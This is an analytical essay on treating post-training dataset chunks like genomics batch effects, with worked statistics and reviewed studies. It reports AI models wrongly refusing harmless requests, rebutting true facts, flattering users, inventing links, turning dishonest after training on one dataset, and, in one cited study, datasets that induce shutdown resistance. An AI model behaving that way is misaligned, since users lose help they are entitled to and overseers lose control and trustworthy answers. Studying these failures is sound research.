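# Treating post-training dataset chunks as batch effects: what genomics methods can and cannot do for spurious format–content correlations

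## Batches in genomics and chunks in post-training

A batch effect is a systematic difference between groups of measurements caused by how a laboratory processed them rather than by what it measured. Genomics researchers, who measure thousands of genes at once, have known for about two decades that the effect of a new reagent can easily be mistaken for a biological finding. Language models have a similar problem. Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant by training it on a mixture of separately built datasets, each with its own quirks of wording and layout. The model can learn to respond to those quirks instead of to what a prompt asks. The tools built for batch effects in genomics might help find and remove these accidental links.

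### Batches and confounding

A gene-expression study produces a table in which each row is a sample, such as a piece of tissue or a dish of cells, and each column is a gene. Each number estimates how actively the cells in that sample were copying that gene into RNA, the first step in using it. Researchers then compare groups of rows, for instance to see whether a gene has higher values in tumours than in healthy tissue.

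Few laboratories can measure all their samples at once, so they process them in groups called batches. *Adjusting for Batch Effects in DNA Methylation Microarray Data, a Lesson Learned* (Price and Robinson, 2018) used chips that hold 12 samples each to measure methylation (chemical marks on DNA that help to regulate genes), so its run of 84 samples filled seven chips. Larger studies go on for months or years, often at several sites, while reagent lots run out and technicians change jobs.

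Yu, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing and mitigating batch effects in large-scale omics studies*, trace batch effects in part to how researchers infer a molecule's concentration *C* from an instrument's intensity reading *I*. Researchers assume that *I* = *f*(*C*), with the same *f* every time. In practice *f* varies with the reagents, the equipment and the operator, so equal concentrations in two batches can give different readings. In one clinical trial they describe, a change of RNA-extraction solution shifted a gene-based risk score. As a result, 162 patients were misclassified, and 28 of them received incorrect or unnecessary chemotherapy.

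How much harm a batch effect does to a comparison depends mostly on which samples went into which batch. For a single gene, write the reading from one sample as

*y* = *μ* + *βg* + *γb* + *ε*

where *g* is 1 for a tumour and 0 for healthy tissue, *b* is 1 if the laboratory ran the sample on Tuesday and 0 if on Monday, *μ* is a baseline and *ε* is random error. The researcher wants *β*, the biological difference; *γ* is the batch effect. If each day's run is half tumours and half healthy tissue, comparing samples within a day recovers *β*, and the batch effect costs little beyond some extra noise. If every tumour goes through on Tuesday and every healthy sample on Monday, then *g* equals *b* in every row and the equation collapses to

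*y* = *μ* + (*β* + *γ*)*g* + *ε*.

Now the data determine only the sum of the real difference and the batch effect. A gene with a real difference of 2 and no batch effect gives the same table as a gene with no real difference and a batch effect of 2, and more samples on the same schedule will not separate them. This overlap between the batch and the signal of interest is called confounding, and it is complete when each group occurs in only one batch.

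Price and Robinson describe a case in which researchers were able to check for a batch effect. A methylation experiment reported in 2014 compared blood from lean and obese men, with all the lean samples on four chips and all the obese samples on another four. The researchers found 25,650 sites that differed between the groups. When they generated the data again with both groups spread evenly over the chips, they found no sites that differed.

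Most confounded studies are never rerun. The best-known example is a 2007 study by Spielman and colleagues, who compared gene expression between people of European and Asian ancestry. They tested 4,197 genes and reported that about a quarter differed between the populations. Akey, Biswas and colleagues (2007), in *On the design and analysis of gene expression studies in human populations*, reanalyzed the raw files. They first estimated the share of differing genes from the whole distribution of p-values, which captures weak differences that a strict cut-off for each gene misses, and got at least 78%. That seemed implausible, since the same approach had given about 17% for a comparison of European and African ancestry. The smaller samples in the European–African comparison explained only part of the gap.

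The header of each raw file held the date on which the laboratory had created it. The arrays for the European group dated mainly from 2003 and 2004, and those for the Asian group all came from 2005 and 2006. Akey and colleagues then ran the comparison in several ways:

| Comparison | Estimated share of genes that differ |
|---|---|
| European against Asian ancestry | 78% |
| Year of processing, all samples | 94% |
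| European against Asian ancestry, adjusting for year | 0% |
| Year of processing, European samples only | 79% |

The last row is the strongest evidence of a batch effect, because ancestry is constant there and the year still shifts most of the genes. The 0% is weaker than it looks. With year and ancestry so nearly the same variable, adjusting for one removes the other as well, and the result would have been close to zero whether or not the populations differed. Akey and colleagues were careful on this point: they concluded that nobody could assign the differences to biology from these data, and did not conclude that every difference was an artefact. Spielman and Cheung, replying in the same issue, conceded the overlap and admitted that the randomisation described in their paper had not happened. They defended their main findings on other grounds, including an independent study that they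 said confirmed them. (Later accounts sometimes inflate the case. Price and Robinson put the number of suspect genes above 4,000, which is roughly how many the original study tested.)

The same overlap still appears in *Quantitative trait loci mapping of gene expression and chromatin accessibility*, a study of skin-type cells from people in three countries. The study measured gene expression and how open different stretches of DNA were to the cell's machinery. The main axis of variation in the DNA-openness data accounted for 72.7% of the variance and tracked the year of the batch. It also seemed to track ancestry until the analysis adjusted for year. In the gene-expression data, a smaller ancestry signal remained after the same adjustment, which was possible only because year and ancestry overlapped partially there.

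### How developers assemble a post-training mixture

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next token (a word fragment) across an enormous body of text. The pre-trained model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous requests. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, commonly in three steps. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) documents all three for a family of open models built on Meta's Llama 3.1.

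Supervised fine-tuning comes first and trains the model to give a higher probability to a good response to each prompt. Training minimizes the loss, which is the sum of −log *p*(token) over the tokens of the response, each predicted from the prompt and the tokens before it. In preference training, each prompt comes with two responses, one marked as better, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. The last step is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model writes its own answers to problems whose solutions a program can verify, such as a sum with a known result, and training makes the answers that pass more likely.

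All three steps need data, and no single dataset covers everything an assistant should do, so developers build or borrow many, each aimed at one behaviour. Each dataset is a chunk, and all the chunks together are the mixture. Tülu 3 dates from 2024 and its models are well behind today's best, but it is a convenient case to study because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released its data. Ai2 lists the fine-tuning mixture alongside separate preference mixtures for the smaller models.

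The fine-tuning mixture has 939,344 prompts from 19 sources. Grouped by purpose, the counts that Lambert and colleagues give come to roughly this:

| Purpose | Chunks | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5 | 334,000 |
| Code | 2 | 142,000 |
| General conversation | 4 | 117,000 |
| Safety and refusal | 3 | 111,000 |
| Recalling and extracting knowledge | 3 | 105,000 |
| Languages other than English | 1 | 100,000 |
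| Following precise instructions | 1 | 30,000 |

Some of these chunks were already public and others are new. A language model wrote the prompts for several of the new ones, starting each prompt from a short description of an invented person to keep them varied. The largest chunk in the mixture, with 149,960 maths problems, was made this way. Its prompts are easy to recognise because they describe a scene, such as a home nurse studying the effect of drumming on an elderly patient or a bored teenager finding number sequences hidden in comic books, and follow it with numbered sub-questions. Prompts in the chunk of scientific questions open with a statement that passages will follow, then give a labelled question and context. The conversations collected from real users have typing errors and no template. These differences are by-products of how each chunk was made and were not chosen to teach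 the model anything, much as the ozone level in a laboratory depends on the day the samples are run.

### The proposed translation

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) named the problem and showed that spurious correlations between format and content in post-training data can affect how trained models behave. A model can even deny a true fact because the question is in the wrong format. The paper draws on the machine-learning literature about shortcuts. Treating dataset chunks as genomics batches is a further proposal, and no published study appears to have applied a genomics batch-correction method to a post-training mixture and then retrained a model on the result.

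| Genomics | Post-training | Example from Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Training example | One maths problem with its worked solution |
| Batch | Chunk | NuminaMath, a set of maths problems solved with Python |
| Genes | Measured features of prompt and response | Whether the prompt contains LaTeX; whether the response contains code |
| Biology | Content and intended behaviour | A question about geometry, and a correct solution |
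| Technical variation | Format | LaTeX, formal vocabulary, a question template |

LaTeX is the markup that mathematicians use to typeset formulas. Format here means any surface property of a prompt that should not by itself decide the response, and content means what the prompt asks for. In the third row, a microarray's columns come ready-made, but someone has to choose which features of a text to measure. No method that starts from the resulting table can detect a quirk that none of those features capture. The last two rows can overlap, since a user who writes in LaTeX may well want LaTeX back.

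Chunk influences format because the people who built each chunk also chose how its prompts would look, usually without thinking about it. Chunk also influences behaviour, but deliberately, because the builders wanted refusals, code or short answers. Content should influence behaviour, and it also varies from chunk to chunk. The developers did not intend format to influence behaviour. The two are still correlated in the mixture, as year of processing and ancestry were in the 2007 data, because chunk influences both.

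If that picture is right, it has two testable consequences. Among examples from the same chunk with similar content, format should be a weak predictor of behaviour. And rewriting a prompt in another format without changing the request does not change the right response.

### Why format predicts the response

The Tülu 3 files have a column that names the source of every example, but fine-tuning uses only the conversation, so the model isn't given the chunk label. The label would help it predict responses, since similar prompts can have quite different responses in different chunks. The model can still infer the chunk from the prompt, and when the content doesn't identify the chunk, format is the best clue available.

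LaTeX can be a strong clue to which chunk a maths prompt came from. Murray and colleagues found it in 23% of NuminaMath prompts and in 0.07% of the prompts in the other maths sets. NuminaMath supplies about 64,000 of the 334,000 maths prompts, so a maths prompt picked at random has about a 19% chance of coming from it. About 14,800 of the prompts with LaTeX come from NuminaMath and about 190 from the other maths sets, so the chance is nearly 99% for a maths prompt with LaTeX. Vocabulary can also be a clue. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the Tülu 3 data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding chunk that makes up about 11% of the mixture.

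Identifying the chunk helps a model lower its training loss because responses differ between chunks. In NuminaMath, 65% of responses use SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Suppose for simplicity that the other maths chunks never use it and that NuminaMath uses it equally often with and without LaTeX. A model that ignored LaTeX would then minimise its loss by giving SymPy a probability of about 12% on every maths prompt. A model that took LaTeX into account would give it about 64% on prompts that contain LaTeX. On those prompts, the average loss for the choice of whether to use SymPy would fall from about 1.38 to 0.65 (in natural-log units). Because training lowers the loss, it pushes the model to rely on the format.

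The general statement is short. Write *b* for behaviour, *x* for content, *f* for format and *c* for chunk. The best prediction a model can make without the label is

*p*(*b* | *x*, *f*) = Σ*c* *p*(*b* | *x*, *f*, *c*) · *p*(*c* | *x*, *f*),

where the sum runs over all the chunks. Even if format makes no difference to behaviour inside any chunk, so that *f* drops out of the first factor, it stays in the second. The lowest average loss that a model can reach from content alone exceeds the lowest it can reach from content and format together by the conditional mutual information *I*(*b*; *f* | *x*), a quantity that is never negative. It is zero only when format adds nothing to what content already says about behaviour. In a mixture of separately built chunks that would be a lucky accident.

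A model that uses LaTeX to predict SymPy predicts well on the training data and on held-out examples from the same mixture, because the same correlation holds in both. But users write formulas in LaTeX for reasons that have nothing to do with NuminaMath, so their prompts don't come from the chunk that LaTeX indicated correctly 99 times in 100 during training. A spurious trigger is a format feature that sets off a behaviour the content does not call for.

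Genomics has dealt with a version of this problem for years, but its methods are worth trying on post-training data only if they can help answer three questions. Can developers detect these correlations in a mixture, including ones nobody thought to look for? Can they correct them without removing what the chunk was meant to teach? And how can they tell whether a correction worked, since a test set drawn from the same mixture will not show the fault?

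## What models learn from chunked data

One of Tülu 3's chunks trains the model to push back when a user is wrong. About 250 of its roughly 11,000 prompts are questions about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, to which the response says that he didn't. When Murray and colleagues asked the finished model when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it falsely replied that he hadn't invented it. The model had learned a spurious association between the form of the question and rebuttals.

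Because one odd reply could be an accident, the researchers built a tool that searches for such failures in bulk. They also measured how Tülu 3's answers change when only the format of a prompt changes.

### An automated search for misplaced behaviour

The tool, SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures), only needs to send prompts to a model and read the replies, so it works on commercial models whose training data is secret. The user supplies a rubric that describes a behaviour and when it is out of place. For example, the rubric for rebuttals covers replies that tell users they are wrong when they are right.

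SURF searches over attributes, which are short descriptions of a prompt, such as "The query is in Russian". A language model extracted them beforehand from the prompts in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. Each round of the search then has five steps:

1. SURF draws up to five attributes for each new prompt, and a language model writes a prompt that fits all of them. A round typically produces 360 prompts.
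2. The model under test answers each prompt.
3. Another language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
4. SURF adds the new prompts to a store and keeps only those with the highest scores.
5. It gives each attribute *a* a new weight, *w*(*a*) = Σ *s*, where the sum runs over the scores *s* of the stored prompts that have that attribute. The next round draws attributes in proportion to their weights.

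All attributes are equally likely to be drawn in the first round. Suppose "asks about a law" then appears in two stored prompts with scores of 90 and 70. Its weight is 160, so it is twice as likely to be drawn in the next round as an attribute that appears in only one prompt, with a score of 80.

When asked whether it remembered Article 33 of China's law on veterans, one model called the question a fabricated jailbreak attempt (an effort to trick it into breaking its rules). The judge gave that reply a score of 91. A reply that doubted a user's account of a Stanford PhD, partly because the names in it sounded generic, scored 73. A more guarded reply to a question about Soviet educational pamphlets scored 31.

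A run usually lasts about 20 rounds, although scores tend to level off after 5 to 15. Murray and colleagues ran 15 in parallel because different runs settle on different combinations of attributes. At full length, these runs total 108,000 prompts for each pairing of a model with a behaviour, and the search returned 75 of them. The table gives the percentage of those 75 that produced a violation.

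| Model | Wrongful refusal | Wrongful rebuttal | Unneeded code | Unneeded maths | Analysis that ignores the user's other needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 28 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 15 | 0 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 32 | 0 | 39 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 0 | 4 | 63 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 88 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 4 | 24 | 60 |
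| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 47 | 13 | 100 |

These rates come from prompts that the search selected for their high scores, so they don't show how often a model fails on ordinary prompts. The 100% for Haiku 4.5 means that SURF found 75 harmless requests that the model refused, possibly after trying 100,000. Low rates are also hard to interpret, because the near-absence of unneeded maths may mean that models handle maths well or that SURF is bad at finding such failures.

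The figures also aren't a good basis for ranking the models. The attributes came from Tülu 3's training prompts, which may be one reason Tülu 3 has the highest rate in three of the five columns. As a judge, Opus 4.5 helped grade its own answers, which might have lowered its figures for rebuttals and refusals, though it did slightly worse than Haiku 4.5 on unneeded code.

The failures were repeatable. For nine of the searches, the researchers rewrote each of the top 45 prompts in 20 ways that kept its substance, then sampled 100 responses to every rewrite. Outside the maths search, the models generally still failed tens of per cent of the time, only slightly less often than on the original wording.

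Some failures depend on small differences in wording. Haiku 4.5 answered "no" all 20 times to "Is 2+5=7?" and to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "Is it valid that 2+5=7?". Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in which wordings caused the error, and without Anthropic's training data they could not trace it to a chunk. The results for commercial models fit the idea that chunks cause these failures, but the better evidence comes from Tülu 3, whose data is public.

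Text placed before the prompt weakens the effect. SURF found fewer and less reproducible failures in Claude models when it included Anthropic's published system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation). Tülu 3 also denied true claims about inventions less often when other exchanges came first, even when those exchanges were ten more rebuttals. This is probably because the model learned to rebut short questions with no text before them, and any added text makes the prompt less like those training examples. People using a chat app with a long system prompt probably see these failures less often than programmers who send bare prompts.

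### Changing only the format

NuminaMath, the chunk that links LaTeX in prompts to SymPy in responses, makes up 6.8% of Tülu 3's fine-tuning mixture. If Tülu 3 learned that correlation, adding LaTeX to an unrelated maths problem should make the model use SymPy more often.

Murray and colleagues tested this on problems from MetaMathQA, a separate collection. They wrapped each problem in a LaTeX command and put dollar signs around its numbers, as LaTeX does for formulas, without changing the problem's meaning. Tülu 3's use of SymPy rose by 50% and its accuracy fell. The model couldn't run Python, so it wrote a program and then made up the output, which was often wrong. The effect persisted even after reinforcement learning on maths problems, which rewards only correct answers.

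A second test used 1,500 logical reasoning questions from BIG-Bench, a large public benchmark. Tülu 3's training mixture includes data-extraction tasks that use phrases such as "You will be shown" and labels such as "Context:", and ask for answers like "YES" or "No". The researchers rewrote the BIG-Bench questions in the same style but did not ask for short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, often a single word with no reasoning, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. The length and accuracy of responses from Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer, barely changed.

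The comparison with Qwen2 makes it unlikely that the restyled questions were just harder. But the two models also differ in their pre-training, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the post-training data. A copy of Tülu 3 trained without the extraction tasks would be a better control. For the false rebuttals, the researchers retrained models with examples added or removed, and the failure rate changed accordingly.

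The BIG-Bench result also matters when comparing models by benchmark score. A model can score below its real ability if the questions resemble a chunk that taught it short answers, while a model trained on different data is unaffected.

Even a small chunk can cause trouble. Only 220 of Tülu 3's 939,344 fine-tuning prompts teach the model that Ai2 made it, yet it sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' models. It also refuses harmless questions about the iPhone 13, apparently because several training examples contain refusals to give technical details of that phone. The topic triggers these refusals, so a method that examined only format would miss the problem.

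### When each subject has its own sentence structure

The developers of Tülu 3 did not plan its correlations, so it is hard to know exactly what the model had to learn from. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) deliberately built a correlation into the training data. They started with facts from Wikipedia, each linking a subject to an object through a relation such as country, occupation or genre. They gave each relation one syntactic template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech (noun, verb, adverb and so on).

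The wording was deliberately vague. For the country relation, one sentence linked the subject to the object with the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". The training set had 21,606 such examples covering 10,225 subjects and 17 relations. The researchers fine-tuned the pre-trained and post-trained ("Instruct") versions of Ai2's OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

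In the test, the model had to supply the missing object. Some sentences used the relation's training template, and others used a template from a different relation. The researchers also varied the words within the templates. The table shows the accuracy of the Instruct models, first with the relation's own template and then with one from another relation.

| Wording | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
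|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

Borrowing a template lowered accuracy by an average of 0.51 across all six models when the wording came from training. Larger models did no better, and earlier post-training did not help.

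Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning, since antonyms did almost as well as synonyms within a relation. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Substituting random words with the same parts of speech lowered accuracy to 0.24 or less, so the sequence of parts of speech can't be the only cue. And in the antonym version of the country sentence, the subject is "perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" the object. Lacking detachment means being attached, so the sentence means much the same as before.

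The vague wording also left the template as almost the only sign of which relation a sentence was about. In one case the model completed a sentence about Catalonia with "province". This was a reasonable answer, because the borrowed template came from the relation that states what kind of thing something is, but the researchers expected "Spain" and counted it as an error. Template and relation were completely confounded in the training data, so nothing in the data indicated that the template was irrelevant. The experiment does show that about 20,000 examples are enough for a model to start using sentence structure to determine what kind of answer to give.

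The researchers also tested finished models on FLAN v2, a collection of older language tasks in fixed templates that is part of Tülu 3's mixture. One task was to judge whether a tweet is positive or negative. For each model, they labeled the templates that led to the right answer as home templates and the rest as foreign, then replaced words with synonyms. After the replacement, OLMo-2 7B's accuracy was 0.85 on home templates and 0.48 on foreign ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 on both.

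This is weak evidence that training taught the models to associate syntax with subject. A template counts as foreign because the model failed on it, so the model will probably fail again when only a few words change, whatever caused the first failure. OLMo-2 is the only one of these models known to have trained on the tasks, and Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative.

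### Later training stages and larger models

The correlations in Tülu 3 arise in supervised fine-tuning, and two more stages of training follow. Ai2 released a checkpoint after each stage, so Murray and colleagues could track an effect from one stage to the next. They measured how often a behaviour occurred on ordinary prompts, then added the suspected trigger to the same prompts and measured how much the rate changed.

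They followed three behaviours in the model with 8 billion parameters:

- giving short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian;
- leaving out an introduction such as "Sure, here is the code" when the prompt contains "Write a Python function";
- using a particular style of maths solution when the problem comes with a long story.

Preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened the effects in some cases and weakened them in others, but removed none of them. The researchers found no simple way to predict which would happen.

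The researchers generally looked for failures in the fully trained Tülu 3 and then traced them back to the fine-tuning data, so they would not have noticed a correlation that later training had already erased. This may make the effects look more durable than they are. Some correlations clearly survive later training, but the proportion is unknown.

Increasing model size didn't remove the effects either. The 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Tülu 3 were all fine-tuned on the same data. Across three behaviours, the smallest version followed the unwanted correlations most consistently, but all three versions showed a substantial effect. This fits the argument about training loss, since a larger model can also lower its loss by using a predictive format feature.

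Preference data can also strengthen unwanted behaviour. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama 3.1 model on Dolci, the post-training data for Ai2's newer Olmo 3 models. They measured four behaviours, each tied to a particular kind of prompt, before and after preference training. Afterwards, the model was more sycophantic about physics, wrote more questionable fan fiction, was better at recognising which benchmark a question came from, and invented more web links in answers on sensitive topics. The groups of prompts behind such behaviours often make up only about 0.1% of the data. These triggers are mostly topics, so the study supports the general idea of narrow, accidental learning more than the claim about format.

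### Newer models

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have replaced the commercial models in the SURF table, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the search or the Tülu 3 format tests on the newer models. It is therefore unclear whether today's best models have the same faults at the same rates.

There is evidence that chunks still have unplanned effects in deployed models. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset for teaching business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. It turned out after release that the data had made the model more dishonest, and Anthropic used the finding to improve the post-training of Opus 4.8.

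Ye and colleagues ran an automated search for datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in an unrelated way, to find out how widely such effects are possible. They collected 6,575 datasets, each with about 150 examples, covering eight behaviours such as resisting shutdown and recommending self-harm. The search used a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, but many datasets also worked on larger models and models from other families. An optimiser produced these datasets, so they don't show how common the problem is in normal development.

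Developers can't count on noticing a bad correlation by reading a chunk before they train on it. Given examples from 64 of the datasets, machine-learning researchers predicted a resulting behaviour correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time.

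## Testing for chunk effects when the chunk labels are known

Genomics researchers usually know which batch each sample came from, and they have several ways to check whether the batches differ. Developers likewise know the source of each example in a post-training mixture, because files like Tülu 3's record it. The checks have long been used on cells and tissue, but using them on a post-training mixture is a proposal.

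A developer would start by making a table of the mixture, with one row per prompt and one column per format feature, such as the prompt's length or whether it contains LaTeX. Two more columns would hold the chunk label and the behaviour in the response.

### Plots and shares of variance

Most checks begin with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the columns of a table with weighted sums of them. The first principal component is the sum that varies most from row to row, for weights of a fixed overall size. The second varies most among the sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Researchers plot the first two components and colour each point by batch. If each colour forms a separate cluster, the batches differ. Researchers also use PCA this way on non-genetic data, such as measurements from microscope images of cells (Serrano, Peters and colleagues, 2025, *Progress and new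 challenges in image-based profiling*).

For a mixture, the developer would draw equal numbers of prompts from each chunk so that the largest chunk doesn't dominate. They would then rescale the columns to equal variance and colour the points by chunk.

A plot of two components can easily miss a batch effect that isn't the largest source of variation. Büttner, Miao and Theis (2018) found this in two batches of identically grown mouse stem cells. After one correction method, the batches overlapped on the plot, but the next 13 components still correlated with batch.

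Adding up the batch's contribution over all the components avoids this:

share = Σ*i* Var(PC*i*) · *R*²(PC*i* | batch) / Σ*i* Var(PC*i*)

Here *R*² is the fraction of a component's variance that differences between batch averages explain. Suppose three components carry 50%, 30% and 20% of the total variance, and batch explains 2%, 0% and 60% of them. Batch then explains 1% + 0% + 12% = 13% of the total variance, nearly all of it from the third component, which the plot leaves out.

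Principal variance component analysis (PVCA) extends the idea by dividing each component's variance among several known sources at once, such as chunk, topic and language in a training mixture. Nyamundanda, Poudel and colleagues (2017) object in *A Novel Statistical Method to Diagnose, Quantify and Correct Batch Effects* that PVCA has no standard rule for how many components to keep and no formal test of whether the batch's share could be due to chance. A permutation test can provide the missing test. The analyst shuffles the batch labels many times, recalculates the batch's share each time and counts how often it is at least as large as the share under the real labels.

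A large share of variation associated with batch can still include biological differences. When Nyamundanda and colleagues pooled 52 colorectal tumours from one study with 34 tumours and 24 normal samples from another, the first two components were associated with both the study and whether the tissue was tumour or normal.

### Nearest-neighbour tests

If batches are well mixed, the samples most similar to any given sample should come from the different batches in about the same proportions as the whole dataset. Büttner and colleagues turned this into the *k*-nearest-neighbour batch-effect test, or kBET:

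1. Reduce the table to its leading components (they used 50) and pick a random subset of rows, such as 10%.
2. For each picked row, take a neighbourhood of the *k* most similar rows and count the number *n*ᵢ from each batch *i*.
3. Calculate κ = Σᵢ (*n*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ*k*)² / (*f*ᵢ*k*), where *f*ᵢ is the batch's share of the whole dataset.
4. Compare κ with a chi-squared distribution with *l* − 1 degrees of freedom, where *l* is the number of batches. Reject the neighbourhood as badly mixed if so large a value would be rare by chance.
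5. Report the fraction of neighbourhoods rejected.

If two chunks are the same size, the expected counts in a neighbourhood of 50 prompts are 25 from each. If the neighbourhood has 35 from one chunk and 15 from the other, κ = 100/25 + 100/25 = 8. This exceeds 3.84, the 5% threshold for two chunks, so the test rejects the neighbourhood.

The result depends on the neighbourhood size, *k*. Small neighbourhoods contain too little data to reject the null hypothesis, and very large ones resemble the whole dataset, so Büttner and colleagues used the size that gave the highest rejection rate. In simulations, kBET clearly separated a batch with 20% of its genes shifted from one with 10% shifted, while a measure based on how tightly batches cluster barely changed.

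The local inverse Simpson's index (LISI) gives a number that is easier to interpret. Korsunsky, Millard and colleagues (2019), in *Fast, sensitive, and accurate integration of single cell data with Harmony*, define it for each cell as

LISI = 1 / Σ*b* *p*(*b*)²

where *p*(*b*) is the proportion of the neighbourhood that comes from batch *b*, with closer neighbours counting for more. The result is the effective number of batches nearby. An even split between two batches gives 2, a 90–10 split gives 1.22, and a neighbourhood from a single batch gives 1. Korsunsky and colleagues also calculate the index with cell types in place of batches. A good correction raises the batch version and keeps the cell-type version near 1, since mixing everything with everything would also give a perfect batch score.

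They warn that LISI is hard to interpret when datasets differ greatly in size, as chunks do. If the 240 prompts that teach Tülu 3 who made it were perfectly mixed with the 149,960 prompts in the largest maths chunk, the average neighbourhood would score about 1.003, compared with 1 for complete separation.

Both tests also detect differences between batches that should be there. Büttner and colleagues ran kBET on blood cells from eight people, treating each person as a batch. Across all the cells, 62% to 72% of neighbourhoods passed. Within a single cell type, roughly 75% to 90% passed, because the people differed partly in their proportions of each cell type. *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics* therefore ran kBET separately for each cell type and averaged the scores.

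The equivalent test for a mixture is to group prompts by content, such as geometry problems or requests for Python functions, and check within each group whether prompts with similar format come from the same chunk. Each group must contain prompts from several chunks. Yu and colleagues report that kBET doesn't work when class and batch are heavily confounded.

### Classifiers that recognise a dataset

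Another check is to train a classifier to predict the batch and test it on held-out samples. If it does better than chance, the batches differ in some way. For a mixture, the classifier should use only the format columns, because topic words would identify most chunks.

The best evidence that chunk effects could be detected in text comes from pre-training data. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small language model to tell which of three large collections of web pages a text came from. Different teams had filtered the collections from the same public archive. The model was right 74.8% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. When the task was to tell C4 from FineWeb, two of the collections, two machine-learning researchers averaged 63% and the model about 88%.

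Mansour and Heckel then altered the texts from C4 and FineWeb to find out what the classifier was using. Guessing would give 50%.

| What the classifier was given | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original text | 87.4% |
| Text reworded by a language model, layout kept | 83.2% |
| Text reworded with no instruction about layout | 79.5% |
| Text reworded with most formatting discouraged | 66.0% |
| Original words, with line breaks and list markers removed | 72.4% |
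| Word counts only | 63.5% |

Format clearly matters, since stripping it from the original text lowers the classifier's score by 15 points. Vocabulary and content also carry some of the fingerprint, and no single feature explains it. A developer checking a mixture needs to know how well a classifier does with format alone, which this experiment doesn't measure.

Post-training chunks are probably easier to tell apart than these collections, because people build them for different purposes and often from different sources. Accuracy rose to 98.25% when Mansour and Heckel tried six different kinds of sources, including computer code, scientific papers and Wikipedia.

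Models reproduce these fingerprints in the text they generate. Mansour and Heckel generated text from three models, each pre-trained on a different collection. A classifier trained only on the original collections identified the right one 89.15% of the time, almost as often as for real text. Fine-tuning also changes the fingerprints. A classifier could tell a Qwen model's answers from GPT-4o's 97.4% of the time, but only 79.8% of the time after the Qwen model was fine-tuned on 30,000 GPT-4o answers.

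Classifiers can, however, tell models apart even when the models were trained on the same data. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned copies of one model on the same data in different orders. Classifiers still attributed text to the right copy about 40% of the time, which the researchers took as evidence that training order alone leaves a trace.

Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026), in *idSCD*, looked for a dataset's traces in the correlations a model had learned. They fine-tuned a model with 14 million parameters to sort texts into categories, such as emotions. For each keyword *u* and category *y*, they compared the model's internal vector for the keyword, *e*, with its vector for the category, *w*:

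*C*(*u*, *y*) = cos(*e*ᵤ, *w*ᵧ) − min*y′* cos(*e*ᵤ, *w*ᵧ′)

The cosine is high when two vectors point in similar directions, and the second term subtracts the keyword's lowest similarity to any category. Together, the scores form the model's descriptor. The researchers took the descriptor of a model trained on several datasets and subtracted the descriptor of a model trained on all but one of them. In all 12 cases, the difference correlated best with the descriptor of a model trained on only the omitted dataset.

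In practice an auditor won't have a second model that lacks just one dataset, so a simpler version compares the inspected model with a model trained on the suspected dataset. For the emotion datasets, the chance that a model that used the dataset scored higher than one that didn't was 0.98. For essays and posts by non-native writers of English, the method did about 3% worse than the best alternative.

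Its largest advantage was on medical texts, but those five "datasets" were topic clusters that Gobeajă and colleagues cut from one corpus, so they differed in subject by design. The descriptor also mixes accidental associations with valid ones, since a word like "tears" ought to suggest sadness. The study shows that learned associations can identify a dataset, but it gives less evidence about how many of them are spurious. Nobody knows yet whether the method would work on a chat model, which has no fixed categories.

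### Comparing the pooled data with each chunk

Chunks should differ in content, so being able to tell them apart isn't a fault. If a classifier can identify the chunk from format alone, then format predicts the chunk, but a spurious correlation also requires the chunks to differ in behaviour. A more useful test is to measure how strongly format predicts behaviour in the pooled data and then within each chunk.

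Consider two chunks of 500 prompts each:

| | LaTeX prompts | Answered with code | Plain prompts | Answered with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk A | 400 | 320 (80%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Chunk B | 50 | 5 (10%) | 450 | 45 (10%) |
| Pooled | 450 | 325 (72.2%) | 550 | 125 (22.7%) |

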